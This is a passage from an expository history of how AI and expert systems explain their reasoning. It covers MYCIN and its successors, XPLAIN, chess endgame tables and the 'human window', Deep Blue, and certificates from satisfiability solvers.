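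GUIDON also couldn't identify which condition in a rule was the evidence. Another rule linked alcoholism to a different bacterium in patients over 17. The age condition only keeps the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. It isn't evidence for the bacterium, but in the stored rules it looks just like the age condition for *Neisseria*.

### A rule without its reason

One of MYCIN's simplest rules barred the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. Clancey recalled that he knew what all the words meant but couldn't understand why the rule was correct, and in April 1975 he wrote an essay about it. The rule is correct because tetracycline binds to growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth, which people don't want. The rule leaves out both the chemical process and the social preference that justify it.

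MYCIN could apply the rule without any of this information, but a doctor sometimes needs the reason behind a rule to judge when to break it. If tetracycline is the only drug available for a dangerous infection, the doctor can accept stained teeth to save the child's life. Knowing the mechanism also helps when no rule applies. Clancey gives the example of a type of meningitis that people normally caught in California's San Joaquin Valley. When it appeared in people around San Francisco who had not been to the valley, newspapers reported that freak winds had carried the organisms there. MYCIN's rules did not cover this case, but a person who understood how the disease spreads could make sense of it.

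A justification has no natural stopping point, since someone can always ask how a drug binds to bone, and then about the chemistry of that binding. Clancey's answer was that an explanation satisfies people once it reaches an idea they already know. Most rules against giving a drug come down to an undesirable change in the body, such as black teeth, and people already understand why that is undesirable.

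Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, tried to automate the choice of what to tell each user by rating concepts for complexity and importance and users for expertise. Their program told a user at level 3 of 10 that overactive parathyroid glands raise the calcium in the blood, which causes kidney stones. If the user asked for more detail, it added the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine. A user at level 7 who asked how the bone broke down got an answer about particular cells and a signalling molecule. The builders had to assign all the concept ratings by hand.

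It was also hard to get reasons from the experts. Clancey found that physicians very often could not explain why a rule they followed was correct. Some of the reasons doctors passed on were false. For example, medical students had long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have discredited this account, but it still leads students to the right diagnosis.

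A rule may be readable without giving the reader a clear idea. MYCIN's rule about protein in the spinal fluid divided the possible levels into five ranges and gave several certainty factors for each, covering bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. The expert's version was much simpler. A level below 40 suggests a virus, and a level above 100 suggests one of the other three. When asked for something more general, the expert said that infection in the membranes around the brain stimulates protein production. MYCIN's version is more precise, but a person would learn more from either of the expert's explanations.

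### An order of questions the program could not defend

Rule 543, the steroids rule, has a different problem:

```
IF    1. the infection is meningitis
      2. there is only circumstantial evidence
      3. the infection is bacterial
      4. the patient is receiving corticosteroids
THEN  the cause may be E. coli (.4), Klebsiella pneumoniae (.2)
      or Pseudomonas aeruginosa (.1)
```

The order of the four conditions makes no logical difference, but it controls the consultation in MYCIN because the inference engine takes the conditions from first to last and may have to ask the doctor about each. MYCIN therefore establishes that the patient has meningitis before it checks whether the meningitis is bacterial, and asks about steroids only after that. The sensible plan behind this order is to settle the general type of disease before the subtypes. The rule's author had that plan in mind,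 but the rule contains only the resulting order, so MYCIN could not explain why meningitis came first.

The order of the rules had even less reason behind it. When several rules could help with a goal, MYCIN tried them by number, which was the order in which people had entered them. It would ask about alcoholism before steroids because the alcoholism rule, number 535, came before the steroid rule. In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient was an alcoholic and, four questions later, whether the patient had lost their spleen, although both questions were about the same bacterium. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) called the order of the rules "completely arbitrary".

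MYCIN allowed metarules, which are rules about the order in which to try other rules. For a pelvic abscess, one metarule gave rules about the Enterobacteriaceae priority over rules about another group of bacteria. The metarule did not include the principle behind this order, which is to consider common causes first.

MYCIN searched very little, but it could not explain how it controlled that search. Its designers had stated the medical knowledge in rules and left the control knowledge implicit in the order of the rules and of the conditions within each rule.

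### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds, which he called strategy, structure and support. For the steroids rule, they fit the three questions about a program's answer like this:

| Kind of knowledge | In the case of Rule 543 | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The rule itself | Steroids suggest *E. coli* and two other bacteria | What did the program do? |
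| Support | Steroids weaken the body's defences against bacteria that normally live in it | Why is the step right? |
| Strategy | Look for factors that widen the range of possible causes | Why this line and not another? |
| Structure | Taking steroids is one way to have weakened defences, and these bacteria are unusual causes of meningitis | Both of the "why" questions |

Structure is the classification that links general principles to particular facts. A program can't follow the advice to consider unusual causes if it has no record of which causes are unusual. MYCIN had very little of this knowledge, and its rules did not even state that *E. coli* is a bacterium. It could still recommend the right drug, because its rules connected symptoms directly to *E. coli*.

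These gaps also made the program harder to maintain. Clancey reported that people other than the original authors found the rules difficult to modify, although the group had chosen rules partly because they seemed easy to change. For example, terms gradually acquired extra meanings. The rules' authors came to use "significance" both for evidence of an infection and for a sample free of contamination. MYCIN's advice could still be correct, but a newcomer would struggle to understand a rule about significance.

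### NEOMYCIN's explicit strategy

In *NEOMYCIN*, Clancey and Letsinger tried to add the missing strategy and structure to MYCIN. They reorganised its knowledge and kept the strategy for diagnosis separate from the medical facts. They based the strategy on recordings of Tim Beckett, a Stanford doctor with a reputation as a good teacher. His advice to students, much of which contained no medical terms, was to ask general questions before specific ones, consider other types of disease before concentrating on infections, and think of serious causes as well as common ones.

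Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983), in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, describe a version of the program with 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and 74 metarules for carrying them out. None of the tasks or metarules mentioned medicine. One metarule was to pursue any unusual causes of the disease the program was considering. To apply this to bacterial meningitis, the program looked up the unusual causes in its medical knowledge.

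Like MYCIN, NEOMYCIN answered a doctor who typed WHY, but its answers described what the program was trying to do. When it asked whether a patient called Mary had a fever, it explained that it was trying to decide whether she had an infection, and that fever is strongly associated with infection. When it asked whether she had been in hospital recently, it explained that it was looking generally into her medical history to round out the diagnosis. A student could apply the second answer to other patients, whatever their disease. Both answers were faithful because the program built them from the metarules that had led it to ask the questions.

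NEOMYCIN still could not explain the order of its metarules, such as why the one about common causes came before the one about unusual causes, although this time the designers had recorded that the order mattered. Clancey and a colleague, Conrad Bock, also turned the part of the program that carried out the metarules into rules. This made NEOMYCIN about ten times slower and too obscure to read or maintain, so they went back to the original code.

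Replacing a strategy with the reasons for it also has drawbacks. A doctor might ask general questions first because time is short and the specific finding is rare. A program that had to check both conditions before following this strategy would need more information and do more searching. As Clancey later pointed out, it would also stop using the strategy in some cases where the strategy might have helped.

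### XPLAIN's record of how the program came about

William Swartout worked on explaining the reasons behind a program's actions. His paper *XPLAIN* (1983) compared an expert system to a person who can bake a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. His example was the Digitalis Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of a heart drug. The drug is hard to prescribe, partly because a helpful dose is not much smaller than a poisonous one.

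In the spring of 1979, Swartout asked medical students and fellows to use the Advisor and ask questions aloud. They wanted to know how it had calculated something, why its advice was reasonable, and what its questions meant. The Advisor could translate its code into English, but this answered only the questions about how it calculated. For a patient with myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, its translation listed adding the disease to one list, removing it from another, and setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. This was accurate, but most of it was record-keeping, and none of it explained why the patient needed a lower dose.

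Swartout's solution was to have another program write the Advisor and keep a record of how it did so. This program, XPLAIN, started with a set of causal facts about the heart and a set of general principles for treating patients. One part of the work went as follows:

1. The goal is to anticipate poisoning by digitalis.
2. A general principle applies: if a finding can cause the same dangerous change as too much of the drug, reduce the dose when the finding is present.
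3. XPLAIN searches the causal facts for such findings. Low potassium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker. Digitalis does the same, and the result may be ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm.
4. XPLAIN writes an instruction to reduce the dose if potassium is low.

When a doctor asked why the new Advisor needed the potassium level, it could give the causal explanation from step 3. If the doctor asked the same about calcium, it gave a shorter answer that included the similarity to potassium. Swartout could also mark record-keeping steps so that the program left them out of its explanations for doctors.

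XPLAIN also had to work out what the Advisor should do if a patient had two of these findings. The Advisor could reduce the dose twice only if neither finding caused the other and having both was worse than having one. Myxedema did not meet these requirements. Swartout looked more closely at the medical literature and found that the disease slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys but doesn't make a patient more sensitive to the drug. The old Advisor had treated it as a sensitivity and had described this step accurately in English, but Swartout found the mistake only when he had to state the reason for the step.

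XPLAIN's justifications were likely to be faithful, because XPLAIN had used the same causal facts to write the instructions. But the justifications were only as reliable as those facts, which XPLAIN couldn't justify. Swartout had rebuilt only the major parts of the Advisor, and XPLAIN couldn't explain the test that myxedema had failed. It also couldn't help a user who misunderstood one of its questions.

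### What is left without the names

In all these programs, the explanations relied on English names people had given the program's symbols. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had already criticised such names, which he called "wishful mnemonics", in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). A programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND may persuade himself and others that it understands something. Envisioning's *Wishful mnemonics* (2026) illustrates the alternative with G0034, a name that leaves the programmer to show what the procedure does. McDermott thought Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver should have been called the "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

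Here is the steroids rule with arbitrary names:

```
IF    1. G01 is G02
      2. G03 is true
      3. G04 is G05
      4. G06 is true
THEN  G07 may be G08 (.4), G09 (.2) or G10 (.1)
```

If someone made the same replacements throughout MYCIN, the program would request the same information in the same order and reach the same conclusions, but a reader would no longer learn anything about meningitis from its rules. Much of what a person gets from the English version comes from what they already know about steroids and bacteria. A reader may therefore get an idea from a rule even if the program containing it does not have that idea.

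One reply is that a symbol gets its meaning from its connections to other symbols, whatever its name. In MYCIN, G06 also appears in a rule that patients whose immune systems are not suppressed have not been taking steroids. This excludes some interpretations of G06, but many others still fit. Far fewer would fit if the program also had rules that steroids are drugs, that drugs come in doses and that doctors prescribe them.

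The largest attempt to build such a network was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Lenat's team set out to write down the common sense that other programs lacked, such as the fact that dead people don't go shopping. By 2023 Cyc contained tens of millions of statements. It could combine them to answer questions that no single statement covered, and it could show its steps. It helped researchers at the Cleveland Clinic find patients who met a study's criteria.

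This supports a modest version of the reply, because Cyc's symbols had enough connections to produce useful conclusions in many subjects. Lenat had expected Cyc to contain enough knowledge by the mid-1990s to learn mainly by reading, but people were still adding knowledge by hand decades later. A network of symbols also can't establish by itself that one of them refers to actual steroids, since it connects symbols only to other symbols. The size of the network made control harder, as Bar-Hillel had predicted for the Advice Taker. A general procedure for drawing conclusions was too slow, so Cyc's developers eventually wrote more than a thousand specialised ones.

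### Keeping thousands of rules up to date

XCON, the most successful commercial rule-based system of the period, had the same trouble with control. Digital Equipment Corporation used it from 1980 to check customers' computer orders and work out how the parts fitted together. XCON's rules contained so much knowledge about each step that the system rarely had to undo one, which made it a good example of knowledge replacing search.

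But the company kept changing its products. Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in 1987 that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. It still performed well but was becoming difficult to maintain. The company was rewriting it in a new language, RIME, which required developers to state the steps of the method explicitly instead of leaving them to emerge from how the rules interacted. Clancey had done something similar for NEOMYCIN, though for teaching rather than maintenance. The rewrite was unfinished, so the three could only estimate how much easier the new version would be to maintain.

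### Explanations built separately

Michael Wick and William Thompson proposed in 1992 that an explanation need not follow the program's reasoning at all. They argued that human experts, when asked to explain a conclusion, construct a new argument from the evidence to the answer rather than replaying their thoughts. The new argument leaves out the false starts and may use facts that played no part in reaching the conclusion. Wick and Thompson's program, Rex, similarly took an expert system's conclusion and used separate knowledge to construct a convincing argument for it.

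An argument produced by a separate program can be a good justification for an expert system's conclusion, just as a mathematician's published proof can be valid without recording how the mathematician found it. But it doesn't show how the system reached the conclusion, and a user who thinks it does may be misled. Suppose the system reaches the right conclusion through a bad rule. The separate program could find a sound argument for that conclusion and so hide the bad rule, which would then cause a mistake in another case. MYCIN's printout, though clumsy, would have shown the rule to anyone looking for the fault.

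In a study published in 1995, L. Richard Ye and Paul Johnson had 20 practising auditors evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system that offered traces, justifications and strategic explanations. Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's conclusions, and justifications had the greatest effect. This fits Clancey's and Swartout's view that users wanted reasons the older programs could not give.

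But the study measured whether the auditors' beliefs changed, so an explanation that convinced them of a wrong conclusion would also have counted as effective. A test of whether explanations help people would have to include wrong conclusions and count how often users rejected them. The result also comes from only 20 people in one profession. Students learning to diagnose patients might benefit more from explanations of strategy, although Hasling and colleagues found that people need to understand the medical concepts before they can appreciate such explanations.

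### Clancey's second thoughts

By 1993, Clancey had come to see a justification as an after-the-fact design rationale rather than an objective record of why a rule is correct. People can keep finding new reasons for or against the same rule as circumstances change. A useful rationale would therefore describe what went wrong when people used the previous version.

This fits the tetracycline rule well, since the case for the rule depends on which other drugs are available and how much people mind stained teeth. It fits XPLAIN less well, because XPLAIN recorded the reasons for what it wrote while it was writing the program, and those reasons determined the result. But XPLAIN kept no record of why someone had chosen the causal facts and principles it used.

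Clancey had once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but he now thought "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been a better title. He also wrote that if he could start again, he would begin by giving MYCIN to medical students rather than by building a tutor. He would show them what it could do and challenge them to find cases in the clinic that it got wrong and explain why.

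## Chess endgames and the limits of human understanding, 1977–1997

MYCIN's rules came from doctors, so another doctor could usually recognise the ideas in them, even if the rules were incomplete. In 1977, Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories demonstrated a chess program at a computing conference in Toronto. Its knowledge did not come from an expert, and it played one endgame, king and queen against king and rook, perfectly. The British AI researcher Donald Michie used it to ask whether people can always understand a program that is always right.

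### Two masters against a table

The player with the queen can force a win from almost any position, and chess players thought doing so was easy. *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search* (Jansen, 1992) quotes a grandmaster's 1977 endgame book that called it "simple enough".

Thompson's program used a table of about four million positions to defend with the rook for as long as possible. *The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984) reports that Thompson invited two masters to play the queen's side: Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion. Every position they faced was a win for them, but they failed to win in many attempts.

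Chess players learn never to separate the king and rook in this endgame, because the rook needs the king's protection. The program repeatedly separated them because the table contained narrow paths that delayed defeat. The players' rule describes the danger clearly, but it is wrong as a guide to the longest defence.

Berliner and Day wanted to know what ideas lay behind the program's play. Thompson could tell them only "It's in the table", and the program could offer no further explanation. This reminded Michie and Johnston of Socrates' complaint, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, that written words give the same answer however often one questions them.

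Thompson also challenged Walter Browne, a grandmaster and several-time US champion, to win from a position that takes 31 moves with best play, the most of any position in this endgame. Browne failed to win within 50 moves, the usual limit in chess when nobody captures a piece or moves a pawn. After a week of preparation he tried again and won on the fiftieth move.

Jansen's analysis of 24 games between masters suggests why the endgame had seemed so easy to masters, who had only ever tested their rules against other people. The players with the queen made mistakes on 32% of their moves, and on average their moves each set the win back by 0.72 of a move. The players with the rook were just as fallible, and on average their moves each brought defeat 0.83 of a move closer. The mistakes roughly cancelled out, so the queen won about as quickly as it would have with perfect play on both sides. Jansen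 estimated that against a perfect defence, the same masters could win within 50 moves only from positions up to 14 moves from the end, but more than half of the positions that take more than two moves to win are at least 19 moves from the end.

### Four programs for the same endgame

Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* compares four ways to program this endgame. The first is to search the full tree of moves, which requires storing little more than the rules of chess, but the computation is impossible. The side with the queen has on average 20 to 25 legal moves and the other side 14 to 16. Even with the lower figures, a win in 31 moves involves about 10^75 sequences. If the program could finish, it could justify a move by showing the entire tree, which would prove the move right but be far too long to read. Michie and Johnston thought that even a million positions would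 be too many. They compared the problem to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, when over a hundred alarms went off within minutes and left the operators more confused.

The second program, Thompson's table, is feasible because a few pieces can produce an enormous number of move sequences but relatively few positions, as Cox (2008) points out in *Play Chess with God*. Four pieces on 64 squares have 64^4, or about 16.8 million, arrangements. Treating rotations and reflections of the board as the same position leaves about 2.1 million, and counting each twice, once for each side to move, gives just over four million.

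Friedel (2018), in *How God plays chess*, recalls Thompson's explanation of how to fill the table by working backwards. In simplified form, for wins by the queen's side:

1. Mark every checkmate with 0.
2. Take back one move from each of these positions, and mark the results with 1. The queen's side can give mate from them in one move.
3. Find the positions where every legal move by the rook's side leads to a position already marked, and mark them with 2.
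4. Continue in the same way until there are no new positions to mark.

The numbers count single moves by either player. The computation took half a day on a mainframe and used no chess knowledge beyond the rules. John McCarthy calculated in *Notes on Queen and King vs. Rook and King* (1980) that six bits were enough for each entry, so two million entries would fit in about 1.6 megabytes, which was still inconveniently large for his laboratory's computer. He suggested storing only some of the positions and reaching them from the others by looking a few moves ahead.

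A table of distances can give a slightly better answer than "It's in the table" by showing, for example, that one move delays defeat for 23 moves and every alternative for fewer. If the table is correct, this is a conclusive reason to play the move, but it contains no idea that a player could use elsewhere. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) wrote in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* that the only known way to check such a table was to build a second one from scratch and compare the two.

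The third program replaces the table with rules. Its designer collects all the positions that have the same best move, looks for features they share, and writes a rule to play that move whenever those features are present. The rules use much less memory than the table but require more computation, since the program must check each position for the features. Like MYCIN, the program can answer "why?" by printing the rule it applied. How much this explains depends on whether the features mean anything to a chess player.

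In the fourth program, the rules choose a subgoal, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, and a small search finds a way to force it. Michie had designed a programming language, Advice Language, for this purpose. If the subgoal is three moves away, the search covers about 1.6 million sequences, or about 25,000 if it considers only the moves McCarthy thought plausible (ten for the queen's side and five for the rook's). The program can answer "why?" with its current goal and the moves that achieve it, much as SHRDLU had explained its actions. This answer doesn't show that the goal was a good one.

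| Program | Memory | Computation for one move | Answer to "why this move?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | The rules of chess | Up to about 10^75 sequences | The entire tree |
| Table | About four million entries | One look-up, or one for each legal move | "It's in the table", or the distance to the end |
| Rules that choose a move | Many fewer rules than table entries | Tests for features of the position | The rule that matched |
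| Rules that choose a subgoal, then a search | A few rules and the rules of chess | A small tree | The goal and the moves that reach it |

### The human window

Michie wanted programs that people could both understand and carry out. The full search is understandable because it consists of the rules of chess and the principle that whatever is good for one player is bad for the other. A person can easily check it, but nobody could follow it through 31 moves. People could use the table, but they couldn't understand it. Van Emden and Vellino imagine printing it like a telephone directory, which would run to over 10,000 pages at 400 entries a page. A beginner who looked up every move could defend as well as Thompson's program and learn nothing about the endgame.

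Michie called the range of programs that meet both conditions the human window. Van Emden and Vellino place both kinds of rule-based program inside it, which seems generous for the program that searches for subgoals. Michie and Johnston estimated that people can keep about seven items in short-term memory and make about 18 simple mental distinctions a second. At that rate, a person would need over 20 minutes to check 25,000 sequences, even if each needed only one distinction, and would lose track long before the end. The program fits the human window only if its goals are close enough, or its rules selective enough, to leave a few moves to consider.

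Michie and Johnston thought designers should give up some performance to keep a program within the "human window", where people can follow its reasoning. In their view, the program itself had to store its information as concepts that people use, and a friendlier display was not enough. They made an exception for simpler tasks such as scheduling jobs, where a manager has little reason to examine how a program works if it does the task better. They were more concerned about medicine, air traffic control and missile warnings, where somebody has to be able to challenge the answer. They mention a program for diagnosing abdominal pain that gave no explanations and that doctors used only because their superiors insisted.

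They also expected economic pressure to move programs outside the window. Van Emden and Vellino argue nearly the opposite. If memory and computation both cost money, they say, the cheapest program should lie between the extremes of the kind of trade-off curve that Newell drew, which is where the human concepts are. But they admit that even the cheapest computers can now store the whole table for this endgame, so in practice a program's designer saves nothing by looking for concepts.

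### Whether every task has a window

Michie treated the existence of a window as something to find out for each task. For queen against rook, the most encouraging evidence is a story told by Friedel. The future grandmaster Peter Leko, then 14, was staying at Friedel's house and confidently tried to beat the computer in this endgame, but failed. He worked out a method in bed that night and won flawlessly the next morning. This is one person's recollection, and Friedel doesn't describe the method, but it suggests that a person can find a strategy simple enough to remember and use.

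Leko needed only to win, which requires less knowledge than winning as fast as possible. Jansen found that a winning position usually has only one fastest move but some 15 to 25 that preserve the win. People may well be able to understand and carry out a method for winning, but not one for perfect play. Jansen also took one arrangement of the other pieces and wrote on each square how many moves the win would take with the queen there. Most of the numbers looked random. He could explain some of them briefly, but he saw no way to explain many of them without showing a large part of the search tree.

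Attempts to write correct rules for other endgames had mixed results. In *Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames*, Niblett (1982) produced a strategy for king and pawn against king and proved it correct. Rook against knight was harder. When Niblett examined Ivan Bratko's rules for the knight's side, which Bratko had already corrected once, they were still wrong. Niblett concluded that attempts to construct a correct set of rules led to a system that was hard to modify and "conceptually opaque".

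Other researchers had computers write the rules. Ross Quinlan's program ID3 took example positions, each with a list of features and a label such as "won" or "not won", and produced a tree of tests that sorted them. According to the Chessprogramming wiki article *Alen Shapiro*, the trees were unwieldy and incomprehensible. Two of Michie's students, Shapiro and Niblett, dealt with this by building the rules as a hierarchy of smaller concepts. But a person still had to supply the concepts, so the method was of limited use in an endgame that nobody understood.

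Michie and Hayes-Michie looked for such an endgame, starting with two bishops against a knight, which Thompson's calculations had shown to be a win even against a famous defensive set-up. John Roycroft, whom they considered the world's leading endgame scholar, studied it but only partly mastered it. They then sent thirteen grandmasters a perfect 71-move line of play with queen against two bishops and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked for their comments to be kept private. Michie and Hayes-Michie attributed this to the difficulty of the problem. They may be right, but some grandmasters may simply have been too busy to reply, and one line of play is not much to learn an endgame from.

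They also reported on CIGOL, a program by Stephen Muggleton that could invent concepts of its own. In one session the user gave it two illegal positions in which the kings stood on neighbouring squares:

| Position | White king | Black king | White rook |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | c4 | d5 | h1 |
| Second | c5 | d6 | h1 |

CIGOL first proposed that, with the rook on h1, any position with the kings on the c and d files was illegal. The user rejected this. The program then proposed a new relation, p39, that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6. It displayed "What shall I call p39?", and the user typed "adjacent".

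This is impressive because nobody had told the program that adjacency mattered. But the user could name the relation only because every chess player already knows the idea. In an endgame beyond human understanding, p39 might be correct and useful without corresponding to any known word. Recognising an illegal position is also far easier than playing a difficult endgame, as Michie and Hayes-Michie acknowledged when they chose it as a starting point.

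There is no general reason why an endgame must have a window, meaning a description that is both short enough to understand and quick enough to use. The rules of chess describe every endgame briefly, and a table lets people look up any answer quickly, but neither guarantees a description that is both. Michie seems to have come to a similar view, as the abstract of a lecture (Michie, 1989) lists "machine strategies not necessarily explainable" and "limits to graspability of solutions" among its topics.

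Thompson's later tables for six pieces included a win that takes 262 moves. Cox quotes the chess writer Tim Krabbé, who compared playing through the moves to learning the meaning of life, "but it's in Estonian". Krabbé thought a grandmaster would understand them no better than a beginner.

### The steel mill at IJmuiden

Michie's main example from outside chess was a mill that rolled hot slabs of steel into thin sheet. The Dutch company Estel Hoogovens installed it at IJmuiden in 1975. Each set of rollers had to turn faster than the one before, and an error could halt the whole line, which was expensive. A computer controlled the rollers, while human operators watched and could override it.

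The managers expected output to rise, but it fell. Van Emden and Vellino explain that the operators could not make sense of what the mill was doing. They were tempted to interfere when the computer was controlling it accurately, and once they had learned not to, they failed to intervene when something was wrong. Michie and Johnston add that operators sometimes left the controls unattended, and that their late interventions reduced output below that of mills with traditional controls.

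The computer's program relied on accurate mathematical models, so an engineer with enough time could presumably have understood it, but the operators had to judge it while the steel was moving. In Michie's terms, the program was closer to the full search than to the table, because people could understand it in principle but couldn't do the calculations themselves.

The case is weaker evidence for redesigning the program itself. Consultants from the British Steel Corporation blamed the link between the operators and the machine. The new mill enclosed the path of the steel, so the operators could no longer see what they were rolling. The consultants wanted to put them in closer touch with the process and give them displays that helped them understand the computer's decisions. These changes might have solved much of the problem without changing how the computer controlled the rollers, though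 Michie and Johnston had doubts about improving only the display.

### Deep Blue

Thompson also built a chess machine, Belle, with Joe Condon. Its design inspired the architecture of IBM's Deep Blue, according to *(Game-)tree searcher search*. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. The full game of chess has perhaps 10^50 positions, far too many for a table. Like earlier chess programs, Deep Blue therefore searched as far ahead as time allowed and used a formula to score the positions it reached.

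Deep Blue's designers had largely written and tuned its formula for evaluating positions by hand, with advice from grandmasters. The formula added up scores for many features, such as king safety and pawn arrangement. A person could understand any one of these features, but not work out their combined effect over millions of positions.

IBM later published Deep Blue's logs, which listed the line of play the program rated best at successive depths, along with that line's score. A reader could see which reply the program predicted and whether a deeper search had changed its choice. The logs did not break the score down into the features that produced it, and they left out nearly all the other lines the program had searched. A complete record would hardly have helped, because a three-minute search at 200 million positions a second covers 36 billion positions. Reading them at one a second would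 take over 1,100 years.

After the match, Kasparov said that Deep Blue had turned down a position with a decisive short-term advantage, "showing a very human sense of danger", as quoted in the magazine Nautilus. Deep Blue chose moves by comparing scores, so a faithful explanation would be that, at the depth it had reached, the move leading to that position scored lower than the one it played. Kasparov's account is plausible and not entirely wrong, because its scoring formula did include features such as an exposed king.

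This explanation would not help a player much. Van Emden and Vellino imagine a grandmaster who has a good move in mind when a computer suggests a better one. They think the grandmaster would probably not change plans just because the computer displayed its move, but might if it could give reasons. They knew of no program that played strongly and could explain its moves. Deep Blue's designers could at least name the features in its formula, unlike the designers of later neural chess programs.

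## Solvers and proofs that can be checked but not followed, 1990s–2026

Deep Blue's logs could show that a move had scored best, but not that it was the best move. Satisfiability solvers, another kind of search program, improved enormously from the 1990s. Unlike Deep Blue, a solver can issue a certificate when it finishes, which a simple checker can use to confirm that the answer is right. By 2026, AI systems were producing certificates for famous problems in mathematics, often before anyone understood the proofs.

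### How a solver proves that there is no solution

A satisfiability problem is a list of clauses like the ones resolution uses. The solver has to make every clause true by choosing "true" or "false" for each letter. If it succeeds, its choices are the certificate, because anyone can check them against the clauses. Showing that no choice works takes more. Here is a small case:

```
Given
1. a or b
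2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

Certificate
5. a
6. contradiction
```

To check line 5, the checker assumes that a is false. Then b must be true by line 1 and false by line 2, so a must be true. But if a is true, lines 3 and 4 require opposite values of b, which gives line 6. Each step is forced, so the checker never has to guess, and it doesn't use any information about how the solver found line 5.

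Solvers produce such lines as they search. In 1996 João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah described GRASP, a solver that learned from contradictions. When a series of choices led to one, GRASP identified the choices responsible and added a clause ruling out that combination. Later solvers may learn millions of clauses on a hard problem. The learned clauses, written out in order, can serve as the proof.

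### Two hundred terabytes

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem asks whether one can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek proved that no such colouring exists in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016). If x3 means "3 is red", the triple 3, 4, 5 gives the clause "x3 or x4 or x5", which rules out all three being blue, and the clause "not x3 or not x4 or not x5", which rules out all three being red.

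A suitable colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, and a list of 7,824 colours is enough to prove it. None exists for the numbers up to 7,825, which can be coloured in more than 10^2355 ways. The solver split the problem into many smaller ones, using a heuristic that briefly tests how much a choice would simplify the rest. The search took about two days on 800 processor cores. The proof was almost 200 terabytes, and Heule and colleagues published a compressed 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can reconstruct it.

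A bad heuristic could have wasted a lot of time here, but unlike a mistaken planning rule in DENDRAL, it could not have made the answer wrong.

The certificate is an excellent reason to believe the result. A sceptic has to trust only the translation of the problem into clauses and the checker, which is much simpler than the solver. But the certificate gives no hint of why 7,825 is impossible when 7,824 is not, or of what would happen with three colours. Each line of the proof is a readable logical statement of the sort McCarthy wanted programs to store, but there are far too many lines to follow, and no general idea connects them. Somebody may find a short argument, as with the dominoes on the chessboard, but there may not be one.

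### The smallest set of requirements that conflict

Most people who ask a solver for help don't want the whole proof. Suppose someone is organising a seminar and has four requirements:

| Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | The seminar is on Monday |
| not a or b | If it is on Monday, it is in the main hall |
| not b | It is not in the main hall |
| c or d | Ann or David speaks |

The solver reports that no arrangement works. The first three requirements conflict on their own, regardless of the choice of speaker. Dropping any one of the three makes an arrangement possible, so they form a minimal conflicting set.

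A simple way to find such a set is to remove one requirement and run the solver again. If the rest still conflict, the requirement stays out; otherwise it goes back in. The program repeats this for each requirement, so a list of a thousand takes up to a thousand runs, any of which may be slow. The result is minimal, but it may not be the smallest set or the only one. If the list also included "the seminar is not on Monday", that clause would conflict with the first one alone, and moving the hall booking would not solve the organiser's problem.

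This kind of explanation passes Southwick's test because the organiser can act on it by giving up one of the three requirements. It works well here because anyone can see why three such short statements conflict. In a harder problem, a minimal set can identify the conflicting requirements, but the reason they conflict may still be hard to find in a long proof. For the dominoes, the set would list squares that need covering but not their colours.

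### Making a planner try the alternative

The Advice Taker could not explain why its owner should drive to the airport rather than take a taxi. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) sets out a method for answering questions of the form "Why A rather than B?" The program turns B into a constraint, plans again under that constraint, and checks the new plan against the original problem. The user has to supply only the part of the alternative plan that matters.

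For the journey to the airport, with invented prices, the comparison might be:

| Problem | Plan | Cost |
|---|---|---:|
| Original | Walk to the car, drive, park | £30 |
| Original, plus "take a taxi" | Call a taxi, ride to the airport | £45 |

Driving saves £15 compared with the taxi. If the taxi had been cheaper, the traveller would have improved on the planner's plan, which can easily happen because many planners rely on heuristics. If no plan with a taxi existed, a minimal conflicting set could show which facts ruled it out.

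The method assumes that users already know the problem and the plan, so repeating the goal would not help them.

The comparison justifies the plan but doesn't record how the planner chose it. The original search may never have included a taxi. The comparison also depends on a good second search, since missing the cheapest taxi would make the car look better than it is.

### Conditions a decision tree did not need

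A decision tree, such as those ID3 produced for chess endgames, reaches an answer through a series of tests. It seems to explain itself, because the tests along the path are both the trace and, apparently, the reason. Here is a tree for "x1 or x2", where x1 is a high fever and x2 is low blood pressure:

```
High fever?
  yes -> admit
  no  -> Low blood pressure?
           yes -> admit
           no  -> send home
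```

For a patient with low blood pressure and no fever, the path is "no high fever, low blood pressure, admit". The tree would have admitted this patient with or without a fever, and fever appears in the path only because the tree tests for it first. The trace is accurate, but a patient who read it might think that having no fever had counted in favour of admission. The age condition in MYCIN's rule about alcoholism was misleading in the same way.

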